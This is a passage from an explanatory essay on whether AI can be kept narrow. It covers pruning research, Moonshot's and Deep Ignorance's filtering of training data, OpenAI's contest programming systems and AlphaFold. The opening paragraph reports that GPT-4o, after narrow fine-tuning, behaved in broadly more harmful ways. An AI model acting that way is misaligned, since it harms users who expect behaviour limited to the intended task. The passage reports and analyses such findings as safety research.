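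The first study mostly recorded what the model said rather than what it did, and the rates depend heavily on the questions. The experiments still undermine the assumption that a narrow change to a broad model has narrow effects. GPT-4o remained a general system after Betley and colleagues trained it on one kind of task, but it used some of its abilities in more harmful ways. A company that tunes a general model for one industry therefore also has to test how the model behaves outside that industry.

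### Removing what a model doesn't need

An AI system with only the abilities its users want might be safer. *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building one.

The first is that a network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. The experiments used an artificial task in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and must decide whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Suppose one task uses positions 1 to 3, another uses positions 4 to 6, and a harder task uses all six. A network that has learned both easy tasks can do the hard one by combining their answers. For instance, if both counts are odd, the total is even. In the experiments, networks learned the combined skill much faster when their training also included the simpler skills. Someone who wanted only the combined skill would still have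 good reason to train the network on all of them.

The other obstacle is extracting a skill from a general model. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem unnecessary for the chosen task. But a skill may depend on many parts that other skills also use, so pruning can damage the wanted skill and leave some of the unwanted ones. Michaud and colleagues nevertheless found that pruning worked better than distillation into a smaller model. They also tried extra training that concentrates the wanted skill in parts they could keep while weakening other skills. Their results suggest that extracting narrow systems is difficult but not hopeless. They used small models, so it is not yet known how well the methods work on frontier models.

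Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to remove one dangerous ability from a large commercial model by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of the test it failed. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

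The likely explanation is that hacking draws on skills Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that understands software well enough to fix its flaws can often work out how to exploit them. The result comes from one test of one model, and more thorough filtering might have worked better. Moonshot also released the model's weights in November, so other people can now train it on the material the company left out.

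Filtering has worked better for some biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did badly on questions about those threats but were not noticeably worse at other things. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, but they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. Developers may find it easier to remove specialised facts, which a model can't easily reconstruct, than a skill such as hacking, which follows from general competence.

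### Do specialists still perform better?

How much people would lose by keeping AI narrow depends on whether specialised systems can match general ones. Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Newell's view that more general methods are less powerful doesn't settle the question.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a comparison. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, the company adapted its general model o1 into a specialised system, o1-ioi. Engineers trained it further on programming and designed a procedure for the contest:

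1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. The system ran them on test inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs.
3. It ranked the candidates with handwritten rules and submitted up to 50 for each problem.

The system scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. OpenAI later tried an early version of o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It scored about 396 points without the handwritten strategies, above the gold medal threshold of roughly 360. It had also learned to check its work on some problems by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing the results with those of its faster program.

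The result shows how quickly a better general model can make specialised engineering obsolete. It doesn't show that specialisation is useless, because o3 was a more advanced model with more training by trial and error. A fairer test would compare o3 with a version of o3 adapted for the contest. Both systems started from broad language models, so neither was narrow in the way Deep Blue was. The gain from trial-and-error training supports Gwern's claim that methods for training agents make systems more intelligent.

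AlphaFold is the best example on the other side. It predicts the position of each atom in a folded protein from the protein's sequence of building blocks. It looks for related sequences in other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest on structures the entrants hadn't seen, its typical error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*). Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

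AlphaFold competed against other specialised methods in that contest, so its win isn't direct evidence that specialised systems beat general models. It does show that a narrow system can perform extraordinarily well with modest resources when researchers have the right data and a precise measure of success. Programming also has a precise measure of success, but language models learn a lot about it from the code and explanations in their training text. Ordinary text contains far less about the positions of atoms in a folded protein.

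A general agent can also use a narrow system such as AlphaFold, interpret its prediction and plan the next experiment. Under Drexler's or Aguirre's proposal, a biologist would do more of that planning and would still have AlphaFold. The disadvantage of keeping AI narrow would then be mainly that people work more slowly. By Amdahl's law, their work would take up a larger share of the total time as the machines got faster.
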